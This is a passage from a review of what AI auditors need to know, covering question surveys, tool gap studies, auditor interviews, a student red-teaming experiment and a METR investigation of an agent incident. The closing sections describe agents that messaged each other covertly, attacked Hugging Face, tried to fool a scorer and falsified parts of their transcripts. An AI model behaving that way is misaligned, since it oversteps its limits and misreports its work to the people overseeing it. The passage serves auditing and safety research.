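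Begel and Zimmermann's respondents voted on whether a data analytics team should answer a question. Someone who already knows how to get the answer has little reason to vote for the question. An auditor who can look up a model's version number in a minute might rate that question as unimportant, even though her report needs the answer. Researchers can separate the two by asking how much an answer matters and, in another question, whether people can already get it. Begel and Zimmermann acknowledge that tools may already exist for some of the questions, although the people who asked them probably didn't know about the tools or couldn't use them.

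An Unwise vote is also ambiguous. Lo and colleagues asked people why they had called a research idea unwise. Some feared side effects, such as developers growing careless because a tool would repair their bugs. Others thought the work would cost more than it saved or that existing tools were good enough, and some disliked the underlying technology. Only the fear of side effects is a concern about harm. A survey of auditors could therefore include a follow-up question to distinguish those who think a test is dangerous to run from those who think it is a waste of money.

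Researchers' judgement is a poor substitute for practitioners' votes. Lo and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how often researchers had cited a paper and how many practitioners called it Essential. Wilson (2016) concludes in *Perceived Relevance* that academics and practitioners care about different things. Practitioners favoured tools that find and fix faults, while several of the academics' favourites were studies of bug data. The practitioners weren't necessarily right, since a later tool may depend on a study of whether bug records are representative.

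Begel and Zimmermann claim only that their list can help guide researchers towards problems worth studying. Lo and colleagues, who include Zimmermann, are more cautious. Although they print a top ten, they write that they do not aim to rank papers, because ranking would be contrary to the spirit of fundamental research. They also point out that practitioners may never adopt an idea even if they consider it relevant. Their caution is sensible, because votes are decent evidence of what people want, but a researcher still has to judge whether a question is answerable and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

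The Microsoft list seems to have guided less research than its authors hoped. Huijgens and colleagues examined 70 of the more frequently cited studies that refer to it. Three explicitly set out to answer a question from the list, and nine others did so in part. More than half only mentioned it as related work.

Ranking AI auditors' questions would also be difficult because there are far fewer auditors than software engineers. Lo and colleagues calculate the number of people to invite as (P × R) / (K × S), where P is the number of items, R the ratings wanted for each, K the items each person rates and S the expected response rate. They wanted 30 ratings for each of 571 papers, with 40 papers per person and a 15% response rate, which required 2,855 invitations. A catalogue of 100 questions, with 115 ratings each, 25 questions per person and the same response rate, would require inviting about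 3,070 auditors, and it may be impossible to find that many.

*Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research areas in AI reliability and security using ratings from 53 respondents. An area needed only three ratings for importance and three for tractability (how feasible progress is) to be included. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to find promising areas. That is reasonable for choosing research projects, but it would be a bad way to find auditors' unmet needs, because a question that every auditor considers vital and nobody knows how to answer would get a middling score when it should be near the top.

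## How researchers check whether tools answer the questions

Begel and Zimmermann acknowledged that a question could rank highly on their list of Microsoft engineers' questions even if a tool already answered it. They thought such questions still deserved toolmakers' attention, since someone could build a simpler tool or get the existing one to the people who need it.

To learn which questions no tool addresses, researchers have to examine the tools themselves. Sillito did this in 2006, following a catalogue of programmers' questions with a description of the support that programming tools lacked. The closest model for a study of AI auditors is *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, in which Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected developers' questions, had developers rate them, and compared the list with existing tools. The expanded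 2026 revision covers 72 tools.

These developers build software around AI models, so some of their questions resemble an auditor's. One worried about running the wrong version of a prompt, much as an auditor might worry about testing the wrong version of a chatbot.

### Building the list

An embedded prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a program sends to an AI model. Liang and colleagues give the example of a programmer building a travel-booking chatbot. His program combines an instruction to be a friendly travel agent with the customer's details from a database, then sends the text to OpenAI's model. If the chatbot books the wrong hotel, the cause could be the wording, the customer's details or the code that joins them. The model may also give different replies to the same text, which makes it hard to tell whether an edit has helped.

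The researchers first identified 41 information needs from interviews with 16 developers. They had conducted the interviews for an earlier study of how people develop prompts, and now analysed parts they had not used before.

They then watched eight developers change prompts, which expanded the list to 50. One developer spent 55 minutes understanding the code that generated a prompt. Another was building an agent to play a video game and found that some of its faults came from the surrounding code, which gave the agent data that included hidden levels, a cause that nobody could have found by reading the prompt alone.

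To protect the developers' privacy, only one researcher coded the videos. A second researcher recoded a random subset of the written descriptions, and the two agreed closely (kappa = 0.86). The researchers reached saturation by the seventh developer, but eight sessions are even more likely than Ko's 17 to miss rare needs.

The finished list groups the 50 needs into 25 tasks, such as understanding what a prompt depends on, and the tasks into eight themes. The researchers then surveyed 50 developers, recruited through a panel run by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Respondents had to edit a popular prompt for summarising text, and the researchers used attention checks to remove careless answers. The researchers asked developers how often they faced each need and how helpful a tool that addressed it would be.

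Asking for both ratings was useful because they can differ a lot. For example, 60% of respondents said they often or always had to find out which model and settings a run had used, but only 21% thought help with this would be very or extremely helpful. This is probably because developers can usually look up the settings in their own code.

### Comparing the list with 72 tools

Liang and colleagues found tools by searching a database of computing research, noting what their participants used and adding popular products. They then labelled each tool's features with the needs they help to meet. For instance, a screen that shows the outputs of two prompts side by side would get the label for "How does version A behave differently from version B?" For commercial products, the person labelling them worked from the documentation.

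The researchers counted a need as unaddressed if no tool had a feature labeled with that need. They found 16 such needs, spread unevenly across the themes.

| Theme | Needs | Needs with no tool |
|---|---|---|
| What is this prompt? | 10 | 3 |
| What inputs should I provide? | 3 | 1 |
| What happened when I ran it? | 5 | 0 |
| Why did it behave unexpectedly? | 9 | 5 |
| What changed since the previous version? | 5 | 1 |
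| How do the versions compare? | 4 | 1 |
| Where is this prompt? | 9 | 5 |
| What happened across all the versions? | 5 | 0 |

Tools were fairly good at recording runs and keeping version histories. They were much worse at helping a developer explain a failure or find an old prompt by anything other than a keyword. No tool addressed any of the four needs that involve the surrounding code, such as identifying which code might have caused the behaviour.

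Four of the 16 were among the needs that developers had rated most frequent or most helpful to address:

- Which other parts of the prompt are related to this one?
- Which code does this part of the prompt depend on?
- How representative are the examples?
- Which part of a change caused this behaviour?

These four are therefore unmet needs. The other 12 may be unaddressed partly because fewer people care about them.

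### The case of "How representative are the examples?"

This was the only need that ranked near the top on both scales, with 90% of raters calling it frequent and 90% calling it helpful to address. Elsewhere in the paper, Liang and colleagues give 92% and 89%, which are figures from the 2025 version that they probably forgot to update.

Suppose the programmer with the travel chatbot writes 30 test messages, all in tidy English and each asking for one hotel. Existing tools can store the messages, run the prompt on all of them and chart the scores. Thirteen tools in the sample had features for defining and exploring such collections, and one, Promptfoo, could generate more test cases. None could assess whether the messages resemble those of real customers, some of whom will misspell the city, change their minds halfway through or write in Portuguese. One interviewee warned that a developer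 without diverse test data will end up with a prompt that is "really good on the inputs you have".

The missing evidence is about the customers, so a better display of the 30 messages would not solve this problem. The programmer could compare the mix of languages, lengths and requests in his test messages with that in a sample of real ones, but only once the chatbot is in use. Liang and colleagues add that embedded prompts are often used for narrow tasks for which nobody has published a suitable test set.

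An auditor who sends a chatbot 2,000 dangerous requests can likewise count the refusals exactly but still not know whether her requests resemble those of people who want to do harm.

### Why the gap is probably larger than 16

Liang and colleagues counted a tool as answering a question even if it helped only indirectly. For example, they counted products that offer starting templates or a shared prompt library as helping developers find relevant prompts. A developer who wants to reuse the formatting instructions from her own project last spring would get little help from either. If they had required tools to answer each question directly, they would probably have found more than 16 gaps.

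The wording of a need also affects whether it counts as addressed. One question on the list is what reason the model gives for its behaviour, and four tools had features for this. But the model's explanation may be wrong, and a developer trying to fix a fault needs the real reason. A question about the real reason would have been much harder to mark as addressed.

The researchers also coded which features tools had, but did not measure how well the features worked. Their observations suggest that many features didn't work well enough, or that developers didn't know about them. For all 34 needs that some tool supported, participants still did part of the work by hand. One participant compared prompts by taking screenshots of the outputs and putting them side by side, although many tools can show outputs that way, and described the process as "a lot of manual comparison and eyeballing".

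The gap could be smaller than it appears. The sample did not include every tool, and Liang and colleagues say they were looking for broad trends. A tool outside the sample could address some of the 16 needs.

But adding tools has so far made little difference to the number of questions without support. The 2025 version of the study compared 48 tools with 51 questions and again found 16 questions without support. Many of the later additions came from machine learning research, most of it about improving prompts automatically. The number of tools that help repair a prompt rose from about ten to 28, so researchers had mostly added tools for a question that already had some. Developers often need to know what to change in a prompt, but they also need to know which code it depends on, and none of the added tools helped with that.

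### How far two coders would agree

Deciding whether a feature addresses a question requires judgement, so Liang and colleagues had a second person recode 17 features from five research tools. Agreement between the two sets of codes, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two coders. It has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, which Breu and colleagues used for bug reports, but it calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each coder used each label, instead of pooling everyone's labels. To get the expected agreement, you multiply the share of items the first coder gave a label by the share the second coder gave it, then add up the results for all labels.

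Suppose two coders judge the same 100 pairs of a tool and a question, deciding whether each tool supports the question it is paired with. Each coder says yes to 20 pairs, and 16 of these are the same. They therefore agree on 16 yeses and 76 noes, an observed agreement rate of 0.92. By chance they would agree at a rate of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75.

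That 92% agreement is slightly higher than the study's, but the coders disagreed about eight of the 24 pairs to which at least one of them said yes. When most tools don't support most questions, two coders can have high overall agreement because they agree on the many pairs where neither sees support, and still disagree about a third of the pairs where support might exist.

The actual check was a little different, because the coders were matching features to tasks. If each feature got one task and chance agreement was around 10%, a kappa of 0.73 would mean they agreed on about 13 of the 17 features. With only 17 features, a single changed decision would move the observed agreement by about six percentage points.

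A bigger problem is that the check covered the 25 tasks, while the main result is about the 50 needs. Two coders could agree that a feature helps with comparing several prompts but disagree about whether it compares their wording or their outputs. The researchers seem to have changed their minds on this point. In 2025 they credited ChainForge, a research tool for testing prompts on different models, with comparing both the wording and the outputs of three or more prompts. In 2026 they credited it only with comparing the outputs, and added comparing the wording to the list of unaddressed needs. They also removed the question of which model or settings to use from the list, so the total stayed at 16.

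The count could therefore easily be off by a few in either direction. Only much more disagreement than this would overturn the finding that debugging has poor support, with five of its nine needs unaddressed. A study of auditors would do better to have two people independently code every tool against every important question, because a mistake on one of those questions could lead toolmakers to work on the wrong problem.

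### Who rated each question

The importance ratings have a different weakness, which is that the percentages for individual questions leave out many of the people who had little use for those questions. To keep the survey manageable, Liang and colleagues asked people about specific questions only if they had rated the broader task as frequent or helpful.

In the most extreme case, 100% of raters said they frequently needed to find other prompts relevant to the one they were developing. But only 28% of respondents had called the broader task frequent, which is at most 14 of the 50 people surveyed. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for the question, another sign of an incomplete revision.)

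If only respondents who called a task frequent rated how often they had its questions, multiplying the two percentages gives roughly the share of all respondents who frequently had each question.

| Question | Called the task frequent | Of those, called the question frequent | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should I change in the prompt's content? | 81% | 86% | 70% |
| Which examples or context went into this run? | 67% | 91% | 61% |
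| How representative are the examples? | 52% | 90% | 47% |
| Which other parts of the prompt are related to this one? | 49% | 94% | 46% |
| Which other prompts are relevant to this one? | 28% | 100% | 28% |

This nearly reverses the order. The need to know what to change moves from last place to first, trading places with the need to find relevant prompts. The question about representative examples falls to just under half of respondents, although its figure for helpfulness is higher, at 71% by the same calculation (79% for the task times 90% for the question).

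The published percentages help someone design a tool for people who already do a task, while the multiplied ones are better for deciding which task to build a tool for first. A survey of auditors would need to report both, because some of their tasks are rare specialities. If five auditors in a hundred inspect the inside of a model and all five often ask the same question, calling that question "100% frequent" would be misleading.

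Liang and colleagues describe their importance ratings as preliminary and warn that their list may miss the needs of safety-critical work, including how to assess whether a prompt is safe. Asking auditors to rate this list would therefore be a mistake. The researchers' method is more useful to copy, and they recommend it for studying developers in other settings.

### Five reasons a question stays open

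The study doesn't sort its unaddressed needs by cause. But its examples, together with the position of outside auditors, suggest five reasons why a question may stay open:

- No tool exists. A developer who wants to know which code a prompt depends on has all the code in front of her, and researchers have already built tools that trace such connections in ordinary software. Liang and colleagues suggest adapting those techniques, but they found no tool that does this for prompts.
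- A tool exists, but people don't use it. Twenty tools show how a prompt's behaviour changed after an edit. One developer nevertheless flipped back and forth between the old and new outputs in a programming editor.
- Nobody recorded the data. Several developers wanted to know the reason for an earlier change to a prompt, but only two could find out. One remembered, and the other had kept a spreadsheet because the prompt was part of a research project.
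- Whoever holds the data refuses access. The developers in the study were mostly examining their own software, so it offers no good example. An outside auditor may know that a company logs every change to its safety filter, and the company may still refuse to show her the log.
- Nobody knows a reliable method. Liang and colleagues expect that several needs may never be completely met, because models are opaque and can respond differently to the same input. A developer can delete a sentence from a prompt and run both versions 50 times, which is good evidence of what the sentence usually does. It won't explain why the model gave one particular reply.

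Each reason calls for a different remedy. A missing tool needs an engineer to build it, while an unused one may need only a better design or some training for its users. If a good tool exists but goes unused, the question is already answerable and doesn't need new research. If data wasn't recorded, someone has to start keeping records, which will help with future questions but won't recover the reasons for last year's decisions. Refused access has to be addressed through contracts or law, and a missing method requires research.

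A question can also stay open for several reasons. No tool in the sample recorded why developers had changed a prompt, and most developers hadn't written down the reason either. Toolmakers could add a field for it, but developers would still have to fill it in, and those Ko studied rarely wrote such reasons down.

The reason may also depend on who is asking. If the travel chatbot's programmer keeps his customers' messages, he can check whether his test examples are representative, and mainly lacks a convenient tool for comparing them with the messages. If he deletes the messages every night, he lacks the data. For an outside auditor, the company may have both the messages and a comparison tool but not let her use either.

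## What interviews with AI auditors and red-teamers show about their needs

Several research teams have interviewed people who audit AI systems, mostly about their difficulties and tools. None of the teams had auditors list their questions and a larger group rate them, as Begel and Zimmermann did with Microsoft's engineers. The interviews still help identify auditors' questions, because when an auditor complains about a tool, there is usually a question the auditor couldn't answer with it.

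The largest set of interviews covers 35 audit practitioners, including journalists, government auditors, civil society researchers and technology company staff. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, draws on these interviews and a survey of more than 400 auditing tools. It argues that the tools focus narrowly on evaluation and neglect other needs, such as discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change.

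### Which stages of an audit have tools

The latest version of the tool survey sorts 435 tools into seven stages. It counts software, checklists and statements of principles as tools.

| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems and harms worth investigating | 45 |
| Standards | Decide what to measure a system against | 194 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's models or data | 13 |
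| Data collection | Gather evidence independently | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a model's behaviour | 126 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Press for action on the results | 14 |

The counts add up to 437, presumably because a few tools fit more than one stage. Standards and performance analysis together have 320 tools, nearly three quarters of the total. Discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy together have 61.

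Auditors complained that they lacked usable standards, even though standards was the category with the most tools. One auditor from a civil society group asked, "What are we auditing for?" and worried that lawmakers were writing "audit" into policies without settling what auditors should measure. Others found the available checklists too vague or too focused on fairness. In an earlier count of 390 tools, 75 of the 184 standards tools were statements of principles and similar documents. An auditor can't use a principle such as "AI systems should be safe" to decide whether a 99.5% refusal rate is good enough.

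Low tool counts can also mislead. The tool survey found no tools designed for cleaning or processing audit data, although interviewees said this was especially laborious. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was finding out what a dataset's tables and columns meant, which ones could be joined and what to measure with them. General-purpose software, which the survey didn't count, can do some of this. But an auditor can't use software to find out what an undocumented column records. She has to ask whoever created it, much as Ko's developers had to ask a coworker why a piece of code existed.

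Plenty of software exists for performance analysis, but some interviewees didn't trust it. One auditor at a startup wasn't convinced that some of the methods were valid. Another pointed out that a tester can vary a model's inputs endlessly without producing a combination that any real user would have. Liang's developers had the same problem when they asked how representative their test examples were. A third interviewee wondered whether it was deceptive to publish an evaluation of one version of a model when other people would be analysing a different one.

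Auditors may decide against using a good public tool for reasons unrelated to its quality. One company's internal auditor preferred to build the testing infrastructure in-house because controlling it gave the team's findings more weight with colleagues.

### Getting evidence and getting results acted on

Outside auditors may not even know which organisations use AI, or for what. Several interviewees wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their systems, including model versions, expected users and the results of past audits.

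Difficulty getting access to the systems they had picked was among the auditors' most frequent complaints. One civil society auditor said that companies mostly let in people who were willing to praise the technology. Platforms that offer data to researchers often make them explain the purpose of the study first, which gives the company advance warning. Auditors who collect the data themselves write programs to copy it from websites, but these programs constantly break and may violate a site's terms of service. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that volunteers had donated.

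Not everyone wanted more access. One journalist preferred to study a system's outputs, which are what affect people, and said that "inside access can actually be a trap" because a visitor sees so little of the company. The disagreement is partly about which question to answer. A journalist can show from outside that a chatbot gives worse advice to some users, but an auditor who has to find out whether the company knew will need its records.

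Some interviewees had completed audits that the company then blocked from publication, or had seen a company unduly restrict an audit's scope. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) includes a survey of AI audit practitioners. More than 65% of them said accountability, meaning a commitment from the audited company to fix the problems within a set time, was an unmet need.

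Auditors' need for accountability is real, but it isn't a need for information. An auditor may know exactly what is wrong with a chatbot and have no power to make anyone repair it. Better evidence might help her argue her case, but she mainly lacks a contract, a regulator or a public outcry to force a repair. A question catalogue should therefore leave out the wish for accountability but include related questions, such as whether the company made the repair it promised. The shortage of advocacy tools is similarly weak evidence of what auditors can't find out.

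### An experiment with AI assistants

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take over some of an auditor's work. They recruited 71 students from one course at a US university, most of whom had never red-teamed before. The students attacked a simulated shopping assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5. Each spent 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with three agents, and about half used the agents first.

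The first agent suggested attacks. In one, a shopper whose mother can't afford her medication asks which supplements could manage her blood sugar instead. The second agent read the finished conversation and flagged possible failures, and the third drafted a report for the student to edit.

The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents. In total, they succeeded in 11 of 248 attempts without the agents and 51 of 310 with them. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 had no success with or without them.

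These figures don't establish that the agents more than tripled the number of real failures found. The students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded, and in the assisted session they did so just after seeing an agent's opinion. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results. It is a serious possibility because students succeeded in 12.9% of the attempts they wrote themselves when the agents were available, compared with 4.4% in the unassisted session. Several said they had picked up ideas from the agents' suggestions, which may explain the increase, but students may also have become more willing to count a reply as a failure. Independent judges who didn't know which session a conversation came from could have distinguished between these explanations.

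The records are also hard to interpret. The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and in 264 of those the student recorded the same type of failure. But the students counted only 51 attempts as successful, so they did not count at least 224 of the flagged attempts. They also rated 133 attempts High or Critical in severity, including at least 82 that they had not counted as successful. Perhaps many students kept the agent's labels without much thought. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged, and one admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping.

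Anyone collecting auditors' questions should be wary of Ko's standard, which was whether the person searching was satisfied. By that standard, the students had little trouble finding out whether a reply was a failure, since an agent told them and they mostly kept its labels.

The average student used 3.3 types of attack with the agents' suggestions and 2.5 without them. The students as a group tried every type in both sessions, so the agents added variety for individuals but not for the class as a whole. Six students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. An audit team that gives everyone the same assistant could end up with less variety than these averages suggest.

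### What practitioners wanted to know before acting

Park and colleagues then showed the students' results to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems for online commerce. This part of the study comes closest to collecting information needs. In interviews of about an hour, the practitioners described their work, tried an attack or two and read some of the students' records. Before seeing a dashboard of the results, they said what they would want to learn from a summary of the whole audit. At the end, they checked which of their questions the dashboard had answered.

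All four interviewees first wanted to know how often attacks had succeeded, where, and how badly. Their next questions differed. One went to the category with the most failures and asked whether the model was at fault or the product lacked a filter that should have caught them. Another turned to privacy, fairness and policy violations, because her team would escalate those however rare they were. A third cared about severity before frequency. The fourth asked who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered.

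Several of these questions are about coverage. If a dashboard shows no privacy failures, the assistant may have resisted 40 attempts to extract personal data, or nobody may have tried. Park's dashboard also shows unsuccessful attempts, so practitioners can tell which happened. It is harder to know whether 40 attempts were enough, or whether 71 students would think of the same attacks as a fraudster.

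The practitioners also wanted to repeat an attack after the company had made a fix. One hoped to use the system during beta testing to see whether successive versions of a chatbot got better or worse. Saving the attacker's message would be enough to repeat a single-request attack. In a longer conversation, the attacker's third message may respond to the model's second reply, and may no longer make sense if the fix changes that reply. Park and colleagues recommend also recording the attack's goal, its context and the basis for judging the outcome. A tester could then pursue the same goal with different words.

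Finally, the practitioners asked about the auditing agents, including when their attack strategies were last updated and whether these included current jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. One worried that AI-written attacks would "converge upon averages" and so miss unusual failures. They also wanted to know why an agent had suggested a particular attack. One practitioner, who no longer saw the job as doing the red-teaming personally, said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

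These questions can affect the main result of an audit. If a chatbot fails half as often in June as in May, its maker may have improved it, or someone may have changed the agent that flags failures. An auditor needs to know which versions of the chatbot and the agent were used each month. One of the 35 practitioners in the earlier interviews suggested giving auditing tools expiry dates, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for findings.

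Auditors' questions depend on their tools, so a catalogue of those questions will go out of date as the tools change. For example, an auditor who writes every attack by hand has no reason to ask when an attack generator was last updated. Similarly, engineers at ING no longer asked whether to adopt agile methods.

The interviews covered only four people from one industry, who can't represent auditors in general. Three of the paper's eight authors work at eBay, which may help explain the choice of shopping assistants. Park and colleagues report themes and examples, but not how many questions the practitioners asked or how many the dashboard answered.

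### Relying on other people's tests

Auditors also read test results that other people have published. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with people who use such results, including technical evaluators, AI engineers and people in policy. The body of the paper gives a total of 12 interviewees from nine organisations, while the abstract gives ten interviewees.

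The researchers had drawn up a framework of what an evaluation report should contain, using recommendations from 52 papers. The interviews explored which items people regarded as "blocking", meaning that they couldn't do their work without them, and which only enriched that work. This distinction is close to the definition of an information need, and it is more useful than asking whether an item is important, because hardly anyone will say that good documentation is unimportant. Because the items came from the literature, the interviews were better suited to sorting known needs than to discovering new ones.

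Ten interviewees raised or discussed the problem that a single score doesn't show what the testers measured. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They trace the score to its source and find that it is accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500. A reader could mistake it for the score on the whole family of MATH tests. Similarly, a chatbot's "safety score" could be based only on requests in English.

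The researchers then examined more than 100,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method). For 96.5% of the results, the publisher had left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. An auditor who finds a published score will therefore usually have no second result to compare it with, and may be unable to reproduce it.

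This comes close to checking whether questions can be answered, but only questions about how somebody ran a test. It also covers only what people have published. A developer may have every missing setting on file and be willing to send it to an auditor who asks.

Company staff may have less use for public results than outsiders do. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. Those four did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations and relied instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback.

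They also knew little about what happened to the benchmarks they had made. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but never learned whether other developers had adopted it. Another said it was unclear what should happen after a bad score, and thought companies often published safety benchmarks for public relations, so they could say "oh, my product is okay". The developer of a mental health benchmark had organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. An auditor who uses that benchmark needs to know how much the experts disagreed, because a chatbot may fail on replies that some psychiatrists would accept.

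*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap among 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. Representational harms are harms to how people see a social group, such as stereotyping. Researchers have published many datasets, metrics and tools for measuring these harms, but the practitioners often could not use them. According to *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), which appears to be an earlier account of the same interviews, the researchers asked each person to describe a real example of measuring such harms. This is a good way to collect questions, because people describing an actual evaluation are more likely to remember where they had trouble than people asked for general opinions.

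The two studies suggest that outside auditors may have to rely on tests that a company's own staff consider inadequate. Outsiders can download the public benchmarks but rarely see a company's user logs, while people inside companies have both and seem to prefer the logs. The evidence for this is thin, because Li and colleagues interviewed few people and recruited them through professional networks and social media.

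### Who is missing from the interviews

Three of these projects each cover part of the method that software engineering researchers use.

| Source | Collected questions | Ranked them by importance | Checked them against tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Technical AI Governance in Practice* | Recorded difficulties and wishes | No | Compared needs with over 400 tools, by stage |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, from four people | Discussed priorities only | Yes, for one dashboard |
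| Reuel and colleagues | Took items from the literature | Discussed which items were blocking | Checked what evaluators had published |

Combining the results would not produce a ranking of needs. A civil society auditor wanted platform data and an e-commerce practitioner wanted to be able to repeat an attack, but they do different jobs, and nobody asked either of them to rate the other's need.

The samples are also small. Excluding Park's students, there are at most 68 people across the five sets of interviews, and 35 of them come from one project. Much of that project's material concerns online platforms, and its tool survey covers mainly English-language tools from Western organisations. Some interviewees talked about Reddit and Twitter starting to charge for data, which happened in 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. Harvey's practitioners measured stereotyping and similar harms,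 Park's worked in online commerce, and Li's had built benchmarks for subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health.

None of these projects set out to study people who test whether the most capable models can hack or help with weapons, or whether they behave deceptively. None focused on staff at government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or at independent evaluators, such as METR. Reuel and colleagues may have interviewed some of these people, but the interviews were about how to report evaluations, not how to investigate a model.

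A catalogue built from these interviews alone would therefore include many questions about fairness, data and standards. It could easily omit questions that an evaluator of shopping assistants may never need to ask, such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested or whether a test environment is really cut off from the internet.

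## A provisional list of auditors' questions

Interviews have produced few questions about the most capable models, but two investigations from 2026 provide more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is about OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, also during tests. Both teams wrote down what they wanted to know, what evidence they used and what they couldn't establish, so a researcher can search their reports for questions, much as Breu and colleagues did with bug reports.

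An auditor may ask a question because a framework or contract requires it, or because she needs the answer to continue her work. Questions from frameworks are "prescribed", and questions that auditors actually pursue are "observed". The distinction matters because auditors may have little use for a prescribed question, and an important question may be missing from the observed ones if auditors lack the access to pursue it.

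### Questions that auditors are told to ask

NTIA's minimum for an audit amounts to three prescribed questions, about a system's fitness for purpose, its performance and its controls. These questions apply to any AI system, but they don't specify what evidence would answer them.

METR has prescribed narrower ones. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published a list of what an investigation of misbehaving agents should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list starts with the behaviour itself:

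- Which models took part, and under what conditions?
- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agent try to deceive people?
- Did different copies of the model collude?
- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

The rest of the list is about causes. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

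METR also has fixed questions for comparing incidents. For each incident in its Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) asks how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and what it did to avoid detection. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in the report. But someone who spends a week on one incident will soon have questions that no standard form includes.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

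In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions in advance.

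| Agreed question | What METR found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they in use or only for testing? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public | Whether a few agents ran on other models |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Nearly all had ExploitGym tasks, and they also got requests from other agents | Whether their training explains why they followed those requests |
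| What happened, in what order? | A timeline from 26 June to 13 July, mostly covering the last week | Why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July |
| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored | How accurately an AI had classified their motives |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Many tried to fool the automated scorer, but few seemed to want to deceive people | Whether subtler deception escaped the search |
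| Did they collaborate? | Yes, through more than 70,000 messages and files | How much of the coordination helped them |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat | Whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern |

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a sensible question, although the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

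The agreement excluded several questions on METR's July list, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which OpenAI studied itself. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI tried to understand why the safeguards had failed and had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and was not asked to confirm its claims.

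Two of the agreed questions turned out to need more precise wording. "What were they trying to do?" can refer to any motive an agent had or only its main one. An AI classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most evidently had more than one motive. When asked for each agent's main motive, the AI chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The question of whether agents concealed anything also needs to specify from whom. These agents mostly wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions.

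### Questions that came up during the work

One of METR's biggest problems was working out how much of the agents' activity its records covered, a question that wasn't among the seven. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. METR later checked how complete this set was by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and a larger check suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

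OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR repeated its check with 100 random messages and traced 99 of them to an agent in the combined set, although a few of the matches were only likely. It concluded that these agents had written well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone doesn't quite justify that conclusion, since 99 out of 100 is also consistent with a true share just under 95%. Many of the transcripts also had gaps, so METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

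The extra transcripts changed one of the main findings, which concerned concealment. On the third visit, METR learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show results that their actions never had. An earlier search for deception had missed this. METR found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They were all small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

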